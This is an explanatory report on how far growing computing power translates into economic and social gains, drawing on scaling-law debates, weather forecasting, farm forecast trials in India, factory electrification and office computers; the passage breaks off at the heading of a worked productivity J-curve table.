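# Does more computing power bring broad economic and social progress?

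## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer system performs, both while developers are creating it and while people are using it. For the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models, compute has been growing several-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the data-centre investments that AI companies have announced at hundreds of billions of dollars. This spending rests on the expectations that more compute will keep making AI more capable and that more capable AI will make people better off. Both are open to doubt. The question is how much an outcome that people care about, such as an accurate forecast, a new medicine or a higher wage, improves with each tenfold increase in compute, and what limits the gain.

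### From operations to living standards

Computing power benefits people only through a series of steps. More of it produces a more capable model, the model performs a particular task better, firms and households adopt it for that task, and the output of a sector rises. Living standards then improve if the extra output reaches people as pay, lower prices, health or free time. A large effect at one step does not guarantee a large effect at the next.

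Developers use training compute once, to create a model, and inference compute every time someone runs it. For most of the past decade, the gains in capability came from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers have more recently also improved answers by letting a model work through intermediate steps before it replies, which uses more inference compute. This affects who pays, because a company can spread the cost of training over all its users, while the cost of inference recurs with each question.

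Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same performance with less compute. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord carried by the research organisation Forethought, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold a year and that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's level. Multiplied together, these give a twelvefold yearly rise in "effective" compute.

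A capable model may still not be good at a particular job. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. He proposes a different measure for each stage: benchmarks (standard tests) for the model, uplift studies (comparisons of people working with and without the tool) for the product, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the final stage, in which organisations and laws adapt. For the product, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) recommends looking at the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and human oversight, which is a stricter and better test than a benchmark score.

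Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and countries. It includes how intensively people use the technology, which a count of users doesn't measure. Narayanan compares an early US figure of 40% of adults using generative AI with an estimate that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

Economists measure what comes out at the far end mainly as productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked: a bakery that makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours of work has a labour productivity of ten loaves an hour. If it installs a second oven and reaches twelve, labour productivity has risen by a fifth, though the owner had to pay for an oven to get there. Total factor productivity, or TFP, leaves out what extra hours and extra equipment contribute. The usual formula is

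Y = A · L^α · K^β

where Y is output, L labour, K capital and A the productivity term. Nobody observes A directly. Economists calculate it as the residual, whatever remains of output once they have accounted for L and K. Suppose capital grows by 10%, hours stay the same and output grows by 5%. With β at 0.3 the capital explains about three points of the growth, and TFP gets the other two. A residual of this kind takes in new technology and better management, and also every error in measuring the rest.

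Higher productivity does not by itself raise welfare. Even Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who is optimistic about nearly every other step in the chain, writes that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined".

### Two ways for a gain to stall

A disappointing result from ten times more compute has two different explanations. One is diminishing returns, in which each further unit of compute adds less than the one before. The return may shrink for a very long time without reaching zero, and anyone willing to pay for enough compute can still get the improvement. This explanation mostly concerns the early links, from compute to capability and task performance.

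The other explanation is a deployment bottleneck, a step between a working capability and its benefit that more compute does not speed up, such as a clinical trial, a permit or the reorganisation of a workplace. Take a bridge that needs one year of design and nine years of approval and construction. Software that designs ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 9.1. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 9.01. The software may show no diminishing returns whatever, and the public waits nine years all the same. (Growth economists call an essential step of this kind a weak link.)

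If returns are diminishing, measured capability flattens as compute grows, whereas with a bottleneck it keeps rising but the outcome further down the chain barely changes. Telling the two explanations apart requires data from both ends of the chain, and few studies follow a technology all the way through.

### Why the shape of the curve matters

Diminishing returns can take different forms, and the differences between them become large over a decade or two. In a log-linear relation, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the outcome, while in a power law it multiplies the outcome by the same factor. Suppose compute grows tenfold every two years, and an outcome rises from 100 to 126 after the first tenfold increase. A power law that fits this rise has an exponent of 0.1, since 10 to the power 0.1 is about 1.26.

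| Year | Compute | Outcome, log-linear | Outcome, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 126 | 126 |
| 4 | 100 | 152 | 158 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 178 | 200 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 204 | 251 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 229 | 316 |
| 20 | 10,000,000,000 | 359 | 1,000 |

If compute keeps growing at the same pace, the log-linear outcome rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling, while the power-law outcome grows by about 12% a year. Returns to compute diminish in both columns, but exponential growth in compute makes this hard to see. Under the power law, the first nine extra units of compute add almost 3 points each, and the next ninety add about a third of a point each. The two curves are also so close for the first four years that they would be hard to tell apart in noisy data.

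Chess shows how a log-linear relation can arise. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) give a simplified example in which every player has ten possible moves. Looking four moves ahead then means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means 1,000,000, so each extra move takes ten times the compute. Their data on real programs from 1957 to 2019 show a similar pattern, with a tenfold increase in compute associated with 242 more points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Chess programs used about 38% more compute each year, or ten times more every seven years. This growth predicts a gain of 34 Elo points a year, and the programs actually gained about 38.

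The optimistic case depends on how progress is measured. A player with a lead of 242 Elo points can expect to take about 80% of the points in a match, which is odds of four to one. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added the same number of Elo points to the programs' ratings but multiplied their odds against any fixed opponent by four. The odds follow a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.6. The same progress can look steady on one measure and exponential on another, and a test score is seldom the measure that matters for people's welfare.

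Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to chess and four other uses of computing, measuring performance in each field's usual units. The exponents ranged from 0.02 to 0.11, compared with estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of ordinary physical capital on national output. Doubling compute therefore raised performance by 1 to 8%, while doubling a country's capital would raise output by 19 to 32%. Compute still accounted for half or more of the improvement in most of these fields because engineers added so much of it, so if the growth of compute slowed, most of the progress would slow too.

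### The optimistic case

In the blog post *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) argues for continued investment in AI. He concedes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it, and adds that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. His argument depends most on his last observation, that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

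Suppose each tenfold increase in spending buys one more unit of intelligence. If each unit triples the value of the system, then spending goes 10, 100, 1,000 while value goes 3, 9, 27, falling further behind at each step. If each unit multiplies value by ten, value keeps pace with spending. "Super-exponential" means that the multiplier itself rises from one unit to the next, so it eventually passes ten, and from then on each dollar buys more value than the last. The argument therefore depends on the size of the multiplier, and the logarithm in his opening claim doesn't undermine it if the multiplier grows this way.

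Altman supports the claim about falling cost by noting that the price per token (a fragment of text, the unit in which companies sell AI output) dropped about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. He gives no figure for the claim about value. His main illustration is a software agent as good as a junior engineer, copied a thousand or a million times. That example depends more on running models cheaply at a fixed level of ability than on making them more intelligent.

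OpenAI's finance chief reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that the company's compute grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, while its annualised revenue grew about tenfold, from $2 billion to over $20 billion. Friar argued that even more compute would have brought faster growth. If the compute caused the revenue, the exponent is about 1, and returns did not diminish. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord finds it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He thinks it would be a fluke if something as messy as a company's sales rose in proportion to compute. Three yearly figures from one fast-growing firm are not enough to establish whether compute caused the revenue. Revenue also measures only what customers paid, which may be well above or below what society gained.

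### The cost objection and the bottleneck objection

Ord himself objects that the steps become too expensive. OpenAI's language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a visible improvement on the one before, and by Ord's figures each improvement took about 70 times as much compute. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate compute to a measure of performance, make such improvements predictable but don't reduce the compute they require. In his view, algorithmic progress doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces the compute needed for every step by the same factor, so the next step still takes a large multiple of the last. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) concludes that diminishing returns appear in practice as a rising operational burden, which only repeated gains in hardware, algorithms and systems can keep manageable.

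The number of tenfold steps left is partly an empirical question. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 before hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data, and that methods will use it two to six times more efficiently each year. On a log-linear curve, the growth in compute equals 2.1 tenfold steps, and four years of efficiency gains would add between 1.2 and 3.1 more. That progress would be substantial but finite. In February 2026, Ord expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 unless developers found new ways to turn compute into ability.

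But he concedes that real-world impacts may scale much better than test scores, which is the point that matters most to Altman. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, describes one way this could happen. If a $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot, value jumps at a threshold, and the average return per dollar is a poor guide to that jump.

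The bottleneck objection is compatible with the optimists' view that models will be capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a "long causal chain" between increases in capability and effects on society, and expect those effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Their example of how long institutions can resist change is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the evident drawbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, list building products, changing how organisations work and getting through regulation as bottlenecks. On this view, Altman's multiplier could be enormous in principle and still take decades to have its full effect.

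They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence from the later links, not benchmark results, can count for or against that view. OpenAI's position here is closer to theirs than one might expect, since Friar says the company's focus for 2026 is practical adoption, or closing the gap between what AI makes possible and how people use it.

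### The choice of cases

The nine cases that follow differ in how directly they use compute and in how many steps follow before people benefit. In weather forecasting, the product is a computation, the public receives it within hours, and the records cover sixty years. Mathematics has similarly few steps wherever a computer can check the answer. Drug development and self-driving taxis have many more, because trials, regulators and physical equipment stand between the model and the patient or passenger. The case on AI models covers only the first step, while experiments in office work, freelance work and software development show what a stronger model adds to a given task. The report includes electric motors, which used no compute, and office computers because both are general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions, and both have had time to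 go through all the steps. The American productivity figures come last. They combine every sector's gains and losses, so the share due to compute is hardest to isolate there.

The nine cases were chosen for contrast rather than at random, so they can show under what conditions more computing power is beneficial, but not its average return for the whole economy.

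## Weather forecasting: sixty years of returns to computing power

A numerical weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and calculates how it will change. The computer divides the air into boxes, gives each box a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, and applies the equations of physics to find the values a few minutes later. It repeats that step until it reaches the day being forecast. Weather services have worked this way since the 1950s and have kept records of their computers and forecast errors, so forecasting offers an unusually long test of the benefits of computing power.

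### Why a finer grid costs so much

Small boxes capture mountains, coastlines and storms that large ones blur. Halving the width of the boxes doubles their number from west to east and again from north to south. The time steps must also be half as long, because otherwise air could cross a whole box within one step. Each halving therefore requires eight times as much computation, the figure that Thompson and colleagues use for each doubling of resolution. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) went from boxes 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. At that rate, this change alone multiplied the computation by about 13,000.

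Forecasters also run the same model many times from slightly different starting points. These runs, called an ensemble, show how much the forecast could change if the starting estimate is slightly wrong, and they can multiply the computation required by another 50 to 100. Many in the field want a one-kilometre grid with more vertical layers and more variables, which would take about 2,000 times the computing power.

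### What the American record shows

The computing capacity of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. From 1972 to 2017, the average error in its temperature forecasts for three days ahead fell from 5.8 to 3.0°F. In 22 observations, Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a drop in error of a third of a degree. The drop was similar for forecasts four to seven days ahead, between 0.30 and 0.36°F.

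Growth of 48.2% a year is 0.17 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At a third of a degree per tenfold increase, that predicts a fall of about 0.056°F a year, or 2.5°F over 45 years, close to the observed 2.8°F. The growth rate is a little uncertain, since the same paper also gives 51.3% a year, and a full trillion-fold rise over 61 years would need 57%. These higher rates predict similar falls, of 2.7°F and 2.9°F. The agreement confirms only the arithmetic, because the third of a degree comes from the same records.

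As in chess, the relation is log-linear: each tenfold increase in computing power improves forecasts by about the same amount. The last tenfold increase before 2017 accounted for nine-tenths of the capacity NOAA had by then. If this pattern holds, the 2,000-fold increase needed for a one-kilometre grid would improve temperature forecasts by about 1.1°F and would take 19 years at NOAA's historical pace.

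In the same regressions, the error at a given level of compute grows by about 0.45°F for each further day ahead. Since a tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about a third of a degree, forecasting one day further ahead with the same accuracy takes about 23 times the compute. NOAA's capacity grew by that much roughly every eight years.

The other fields in the study show a similar pattern, on much weaker data in two cases.

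| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold compute | Variation that compute explains | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error | 0.33°F less | 94% | 22 |
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go (a board game) | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that find oil | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |
| Protein structure | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |

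Oil companies use supercomputers to turn echoes from underground into maps of the rock. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies but kept only BP, because ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points and Chevron's recorded success rate jumped between 0 and 100% from year to year. They estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power raised BP's drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, but that with computing power held fixed, the rate fell by 14 points a year as the easy oil ran out. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year, which added only about 10 points a year, so on these estimates it slowed the decline but did not reverse it. One company's offshore wells are weak evidence for any general figure.

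Predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence may help in finding medicines. The researchers reviewed about 200 papers from a regular prediction contest but could determine how much computation was used for only five systems, including Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and 2. Even then, they had to estimate the figure for AlphaFold 1 by scaling up from another program.

### Whether the computers caused the improvement

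Two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate whether or not one causes the other. To show that computing power improves forecasts, Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from engineering practice. Before NOAA buys a machine twice as fast, it can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours on its current machine and see whether the forecast improves. In an MIT News Q&A, Thompson adds that forecast performance jumped when NOAA installed large new computers all at once. The paper also cites the hundreds of millions of dollars that owners spent on these systems, though this mostly shows that the buyers believed more computing power would help.

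A statistical test in the paper's appendix, which compares changes from one observation to the next to remove the upward trend shared by compute and accuracy, gives weaker support. For three-day forecasts, a tenfold increase in compute was still associated with a 0.21°F drop in forecast error. For four- to seven-day forecasts, the estimated drops were smaller, between 0.06 and 0.17°F, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The test could miss delayed gains, since modellers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

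The test runs are strong evidence that more compute improves forecasts. It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from compute, because satellites, measuring stations and methods improved over the same decades. For example, Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that an upgrade of ECMWF's physics model in November 2024 brought the largest gain in the centre's upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. The changes included adding temperature readings from near the ground and representing the model's uncertainty in a new way. A finer grid in one part of the system also contributed, but a faster computer running the old program would not have had the same effect.

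The protein data include a cleaner test of compute's effect, because one group ran the same program with increasing amounts of compute. The fitted gain was only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100 per tenfold increase (given as 3 to 8% in the paper's text), compared with 6.7 points across different programs. Most of the larger gain probably reflects new methods that needed the extra compute. The third of a degree in weather is best read the same way, as the combined return to compute and the science that used it.

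### Models that learn from past weather

Since 2023, technology companies and weather services have introduced forecasting models that solve no physical equations. Developers train such a model on decades of past weather. They give it the state of the atmosphere at one moment, have it predict the state six hours later, and adjust its internal numbers to reduce the error. To forecast ten days ahead, the model runs 40 times, using each prediction as the input for the next.

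A learned weather model does most of its computation once, during training, whereas a physics model does all of its computation again for every forecast. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's 2023 model, took about four weeks to train on 32 specialised chips. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) matched GraphCast's accuracy with a simpler design that trained in about six hours on 32 chips of a comparable generation. They estimate that this took about a seventeenth of the arithmetic.

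Learned models take far less energy and computing power to run than physics models. ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), produces forecasts ten times faster than its physics model and uses about a thousandth of the energy, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026). NOAA's equivalent uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics model and finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026). TechSpot notes that NOAA's savings don't account for the energy used in training.

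If the historical relation had held, cutting computing power to 0.3%, a drop of 2.5 factors of ten, would have added about 0.8°F to the three-day error. NOAA instead reported better accuracy for large-scale weather and tropical storm tracks. ECMWF found that AIFS typically reduced medium-range errors by 5 to 15%. Under the old relation, a gain of that size from a starting error of 3°F would have required three to eight years of growth in computing power. This comparison is rough because it applies an American temperature record to a European model's scores, but the new method clearly improved accuracy without the added computing power that the old relation would have required.

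Learned models have scaling laws of their own. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five designs under the same conditions and found that the error in a six-hour forecast falls as a power of D, the amount of data the model processes:

L = α · D^(−β)

The exponent β ranged from 0.34 to 0.51 across the designs. At 0.51, ten times the data cuts the error measure to less than a third. These exponents are far higher than the 0.02 to 0.04 for the error of NOAA's forecasts, but a training score for six hours ahead is a much narrower measure than a temperature error at three days. D also counts repeated passes over the same weather, so ten times the data may not mean ten times as many different days.

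Returns to computing power are diminishing in machine-learned forecasting too, this time because data is scarce. Subramanian and colleagues fitted a scaling law over a thousandfold range of training compute, then trained two models with 5 and 37.5 times the largest budget in the fit. Both were less accurate than the law predicted. The larger one had gone through the training archive about 14 times and had begun to memorise it. The archive holds about 350,000 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2022. Collecting one ten times as long would take about four centuries, so finer data or measurements that the archive leaves out may help sooner.

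### How the two kinds compare in 2025 and 2026

Learned models are now ahead on many standard scores. Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS improved rain and snow forecasts by about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. Google DeepMind's hurricane model gave the most accurate storm track forecasts of 2026 up to early September, beating even the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The hurricane specialist Lowry (2026) writes in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that it was the model's second such season. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better than the physics model but tends to underestimate their strength, and a town deciding whether to evacuate needs accurate forecasts of both.

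Results conflict on whether AIFS or the physics model forecasts wind better. ECMWF's advisory committee found AIFS better for wind near the ground, especially over Europe and over flat terrain. Kocsis and Baran checked both of the centre's ensembles against more than 9,000 stations around the world from July to November 2025, and the physics ensemble was clearly better at every forecast range. After they statistically corrected each system's recurring errors, the gap shrank and was mostly significant only for the first days of the forecast. AIFS's coarser grid, about 30 kilometres compared with the physics model's 9, may explain part of the gap, because local wind depends heavily on hills and coasts.

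Average error can also favour a forecast that is too smooth. A forecast that puts a storm 100 kilometres from its true position is wrong both where it predicted the storm and where the storm occurred, while a forecast of no storm is wrong only where the storm occurred. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore tends to blur features it cannot locate accurately. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) found this in every learned model they examined in *WP-MIP*, a comparison backed by the World Meteorological Organization. All the models had too little wind energy at scales below about 2,000 kilometres. The Chinese weather service's model had the lowest temperature error beyond day seven because it suppressed detail.

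Smoothing is also central to the dispute about extremes. Zhang and colleagues reported that learned models underestimate record heat, cold and wind, and that the error grows with the margin by which the record is broken. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that those models issue a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 43°C, and the local record is 40°C. The average is 39°C, so the single forecast shows no record, while a good ensemble gives a one-in-three chance of breaking it.

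They therefore tested four learned ensembles on the temperature and wind records set on land worldwide in 2022, using scores that penalise both false alarms and missed events. The learned ensembles beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on record heat and cold at almost every forecast range. Their advantage on wind faded as the records became more extreme. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found the same for heat in all regions and confirmed it with station measurements.

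That is good evidence against the claim that learned models fail whenever the weather is unlike any in their training data. However, when Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single-forecast models for 2020, they found that changing only the dataset used to check the forecasts could reverse the models' ranking.

### What the new models still need

ECMWF made ERA5, the archive that most learned models train on, by combining past observations with a physics model, which fills in the places and heights where nobody measured. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate (2026)* points out that most learned models in this sense already combine machine learning with physics. The 0.3% figure leaves out both the training and the decades of earlier computing behind ERA5.

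Learned models still depend on physics models every day. The May 2026 version of ECMWF's learned ensemble starts from the same estimate of the current atmosphere as its physics model. ECMWF produces that estimate by reconciling satellite, aircraft and station data with a short physics forecast. Learned models also supply only some of the quantities that weather services need. Several centres now run hybrids, in which the learned forecast steers the large-scale pattern of a physics model and the physics model supplies the local detail. This restores realistic variation but also brings back the computation needed to run the physics model.

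ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that uses no physics model. It trains only on observations, processes the latest 30 hours of data in sequence, and can issue a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. If it matches the established systems, it will remove the need for physics-based training data. It will depend on satellites and weather stations even more directly than those systems do.

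### From the forecast to the farmer

Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the United States. That total covers all forecasts, so it is little help in estimating the value of reducing the error by another third of a degree. A more accurate forecast helps only people who change a decision because of it. A farmer who will sow on the same day whatever the forecast gains nothing. For this reason, *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill (2025)* tests forecasts on decisions that depend on the weather.

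The best evidence on such decisions comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Telangana, summarised in NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*. Farmers there must choose crops and buy seed before they know when the monsoon will arrive. The economists Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and three colleagues offered some villages a forecast of the monsoon's onset about 40 days ahead, and gave other villages no forecast. They first asked each farmer when he or she expected the rains, so that they could tell whether the forecast was good or bad news for that farmer.

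Farmers who learned that the season would be longer than they had expected planted more land, added crops and spent 34% more before the harvest, according to the Innovation Commission (2025), a panel on agriculture and climate. Those who received bad news adjusted in the opposite direction. EPIC India, citing the World Bank, reports net savings of up to $560 for some farmers. The University of Chicago says that early forecasts nearly doubled annual incomes. The changes in planting and spending are well established, but the income claim calls for more caution, since higher spending is not income. The forecast was right about 73% of the time in tests on the past fifty years, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. A farmer who invests a third more because of a wrong forecast could lose heavily, and the trial could not measure that risk because it covered only one season,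 when the forecast was extremely accurate.

The gain also did not come from a bigger computer. The forecast in the trial used a method from 2016, before the learned models existed. Forecasts were not reaching most of the farmers, and fewer than 10% reported getting them from the government or its advisers.

Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes a 2024 pilot in India that sent seasonal rainfall forecasts by text message to 8.6 million farmers. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's onset up to four weeks ahead. The rains reached the south early that year and then stalled for about 20 days, a pause the forecasts had predicted. Human Progress cites a survey in which about a quarter of farmers said they had changed their plans.

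People's reports of their own behaviour are weak evidence that the messages worked, since some would have changed their plans anyway. According to Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025*, the organisers also chose at random which areas of Odisha state would receive the messages. Comparing areas with and without them can show whether the messages changed what farmers did. Success should not be assumed, because the Innovation Commission reports that in earlier trials, text messages with weather and market information did not change farmers' behaviour in Maharashtra, and an estimated saving of $103 per farmer in Colombia was too imprecise to rely on.

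Cheap forecasts could matter most in poorer countries, where few weather services can afford a supercomputer. None of the 11 institutions that contributed models to the World Meteorological Organization's comparison is in Africa or South Asia. A learned model often runs on a single graphics chip, so computing costs need no longer stop a national service from producing its own forecasts. A lack of measurements is harder to overcome. Where a country has few stations and balloons, the starting estimate is less certain, the training archive relies more on the physics model's estimates, and forecasters have few measurements to check the results against. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues argue that services need robust guarantees of quality before they base public warnings on these models, and for local weather those guarantees require local measurements.

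## Electric motors and office computers: gains that came decades late

American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not grow rapidly until the 1920s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David used that delay to explain why office computers had not yet done much for productivity. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) He pointed out that 1900 was about as long after the invention of the light bulb as 1990 was after the first microprocessors. Only 3% of homes had electric lighting in 1900, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023).

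### From one large motor to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, with leather belts carrying the motion down to rows of machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire plant.

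Early adopters of electricity usually replaced the steam engine with one or two large motors and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The change could save fuel, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a factory that cut its coal use by a quarter lowered its total costs by less than 1%.

From the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft ("group drive"), which let them shut down one department without stopping the others. The large gains came with "unit drive", a separate motor on each machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along the shaft. Overhead cranes could move materials through the space that belts had filled, and buildings could have a lighter structure and a single storey. In reports from 1901, manufacturers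 often described output gains of 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. They were enthusiasts describing their own factories, so the figures are probably too high.

Engineers understood the advantages two decades before most factories had them. Several things held adoption back. Owners would not scrap steam-powered plants that still worked. Unit drive needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because every motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines around motors and had still not finished in 1928. Cheap power from central stations became widely available only after about 1914. David added that the country had to train factory architects and electrical engineers in the new approach.

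| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour (1899 = 100) | Yearly growth over the decade before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 5.6% |

Electricity's share of factory power grew by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 in the 1920s, but output per hour grew five times as fast in the 1920s. The amount of electric power was evidently a poor predictor of how much factories benefited from it.

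### How much of the 1920s surge came from electricity

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electrification was one such cause, and more expensive labour was another. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use workers' time better just as the new motors made that easier. Growth-accounting studies attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing to electricity.

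British factories adopted the same technology later but faster than American ones, and by the end of the 1930s they were about as electrified. Their TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, but stayed far below the American rate. David and Wright suspect that differences in management and schooling explain much of the gap.

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) tracks changes within individual factories, which national totals cannot show, using records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83% over that period. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by 10% and their total factor productivity by 9%, relative to mills that did not. The comparison accounts for permanent differences between mills, such as a good location, but not for a change of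 manager in the same year that a mill electrified.

The extra machinery and horsepower explained little of the gain. The mills did not run more night shifts or make more valuable cloth, so Damron concludes by elimination that they must have rearranged their machines. Fully electrified mills also did much better than mills that combined electricity with steam or water. That fits David's account, but this comparison is weaker because it does not remove permanent differences between the two groups of mills.

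A 10% gain is small beside the 72% rise in output per hour across manufacturing in the 1920s. Part of the difference may come from factories that already had motors and moved from group to unit drive, a switch that Damron's records do not identify. New factories, assembly lines and the changed labour market probably account for much of the rest. In the cotton mills, electrification raised pay by about 4.5% for the best-paid men and about 3.5% for the best-paid women, but left the lowest wages unchanged.

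### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

One explanation is that businesses still had few computers. David and Wright cite estimates that office and computing machinery provided 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979. They judged that by the end of the 1980s computers had spread through the economy about as far as electrification had spread through manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century.

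How offices used computers also mattered. Many companies kept their mainframes and used personal computers largely as terminals for them. Staff produced better-looking documents and more reports, but companies hardly changed how they organised the work. David and Wright compare this to group drive, which added motors to a factory without changing its layout. The statistics also did not capture some improvements, such as being able to phone an airline reservation desk at any hour.

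The surge came in the mid-1990s. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, estimated how much information technology (IT) contributed to it:

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity, per year | Part credited to IT |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.6% | 0.8 points |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1% | 1.5 points |
| 2004–2012 | 1.6% | 0.6 points |

The IT column combines the effect of giving workers more computers and software with the rapid productivity growth of the industries that make them. By this accounting, IT supplied about half of all growth even during the years Solow complained about, and about half of the later acceleration. But if a retailer reorganised its warehouses around new software, most of the benefit would appear outside the IT column, as ordinary TFP.

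The computer boom lasted less than a decade. The electrical boom was similarly short. TFP growth in manufacturing fell back to about 2% a year from 1929 to 1937, although the Depression makes that period hard to interpret. Reorganising raises the level of productivity, so once most firms have reorganised, growth slows again unless something else raises productivity further.

### The productivity J-curve

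Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that part of the delay is a measurement error, which later changes direction. Because TFP is what remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital, any asset they fail to count distorts it. To use a general-purpose technology well, a firm has to redesign its processes, train its staff and adapt its software. This work creates a lasting, intangible asset that national accounts mostly leave out. While the firm is building the asset, the accounts include the hours spent on it but not the result, so they understate productivity. Once the asset is in use, the accounts include the extra goods it helps to produce but leave the asset out of capital, so they overstate productivity.

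Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and design a new way of working, which creates an asset worth $2 million. From year three, everyone uses the new method and produces 10% more. Assume this asset has to yield $0.4 million a year to cover its wear and a normal return, and that from year four the firm has four workers updating it.

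| Year | Workers on redesign | Goods produced | Intangible asset built | Yield of the asset | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
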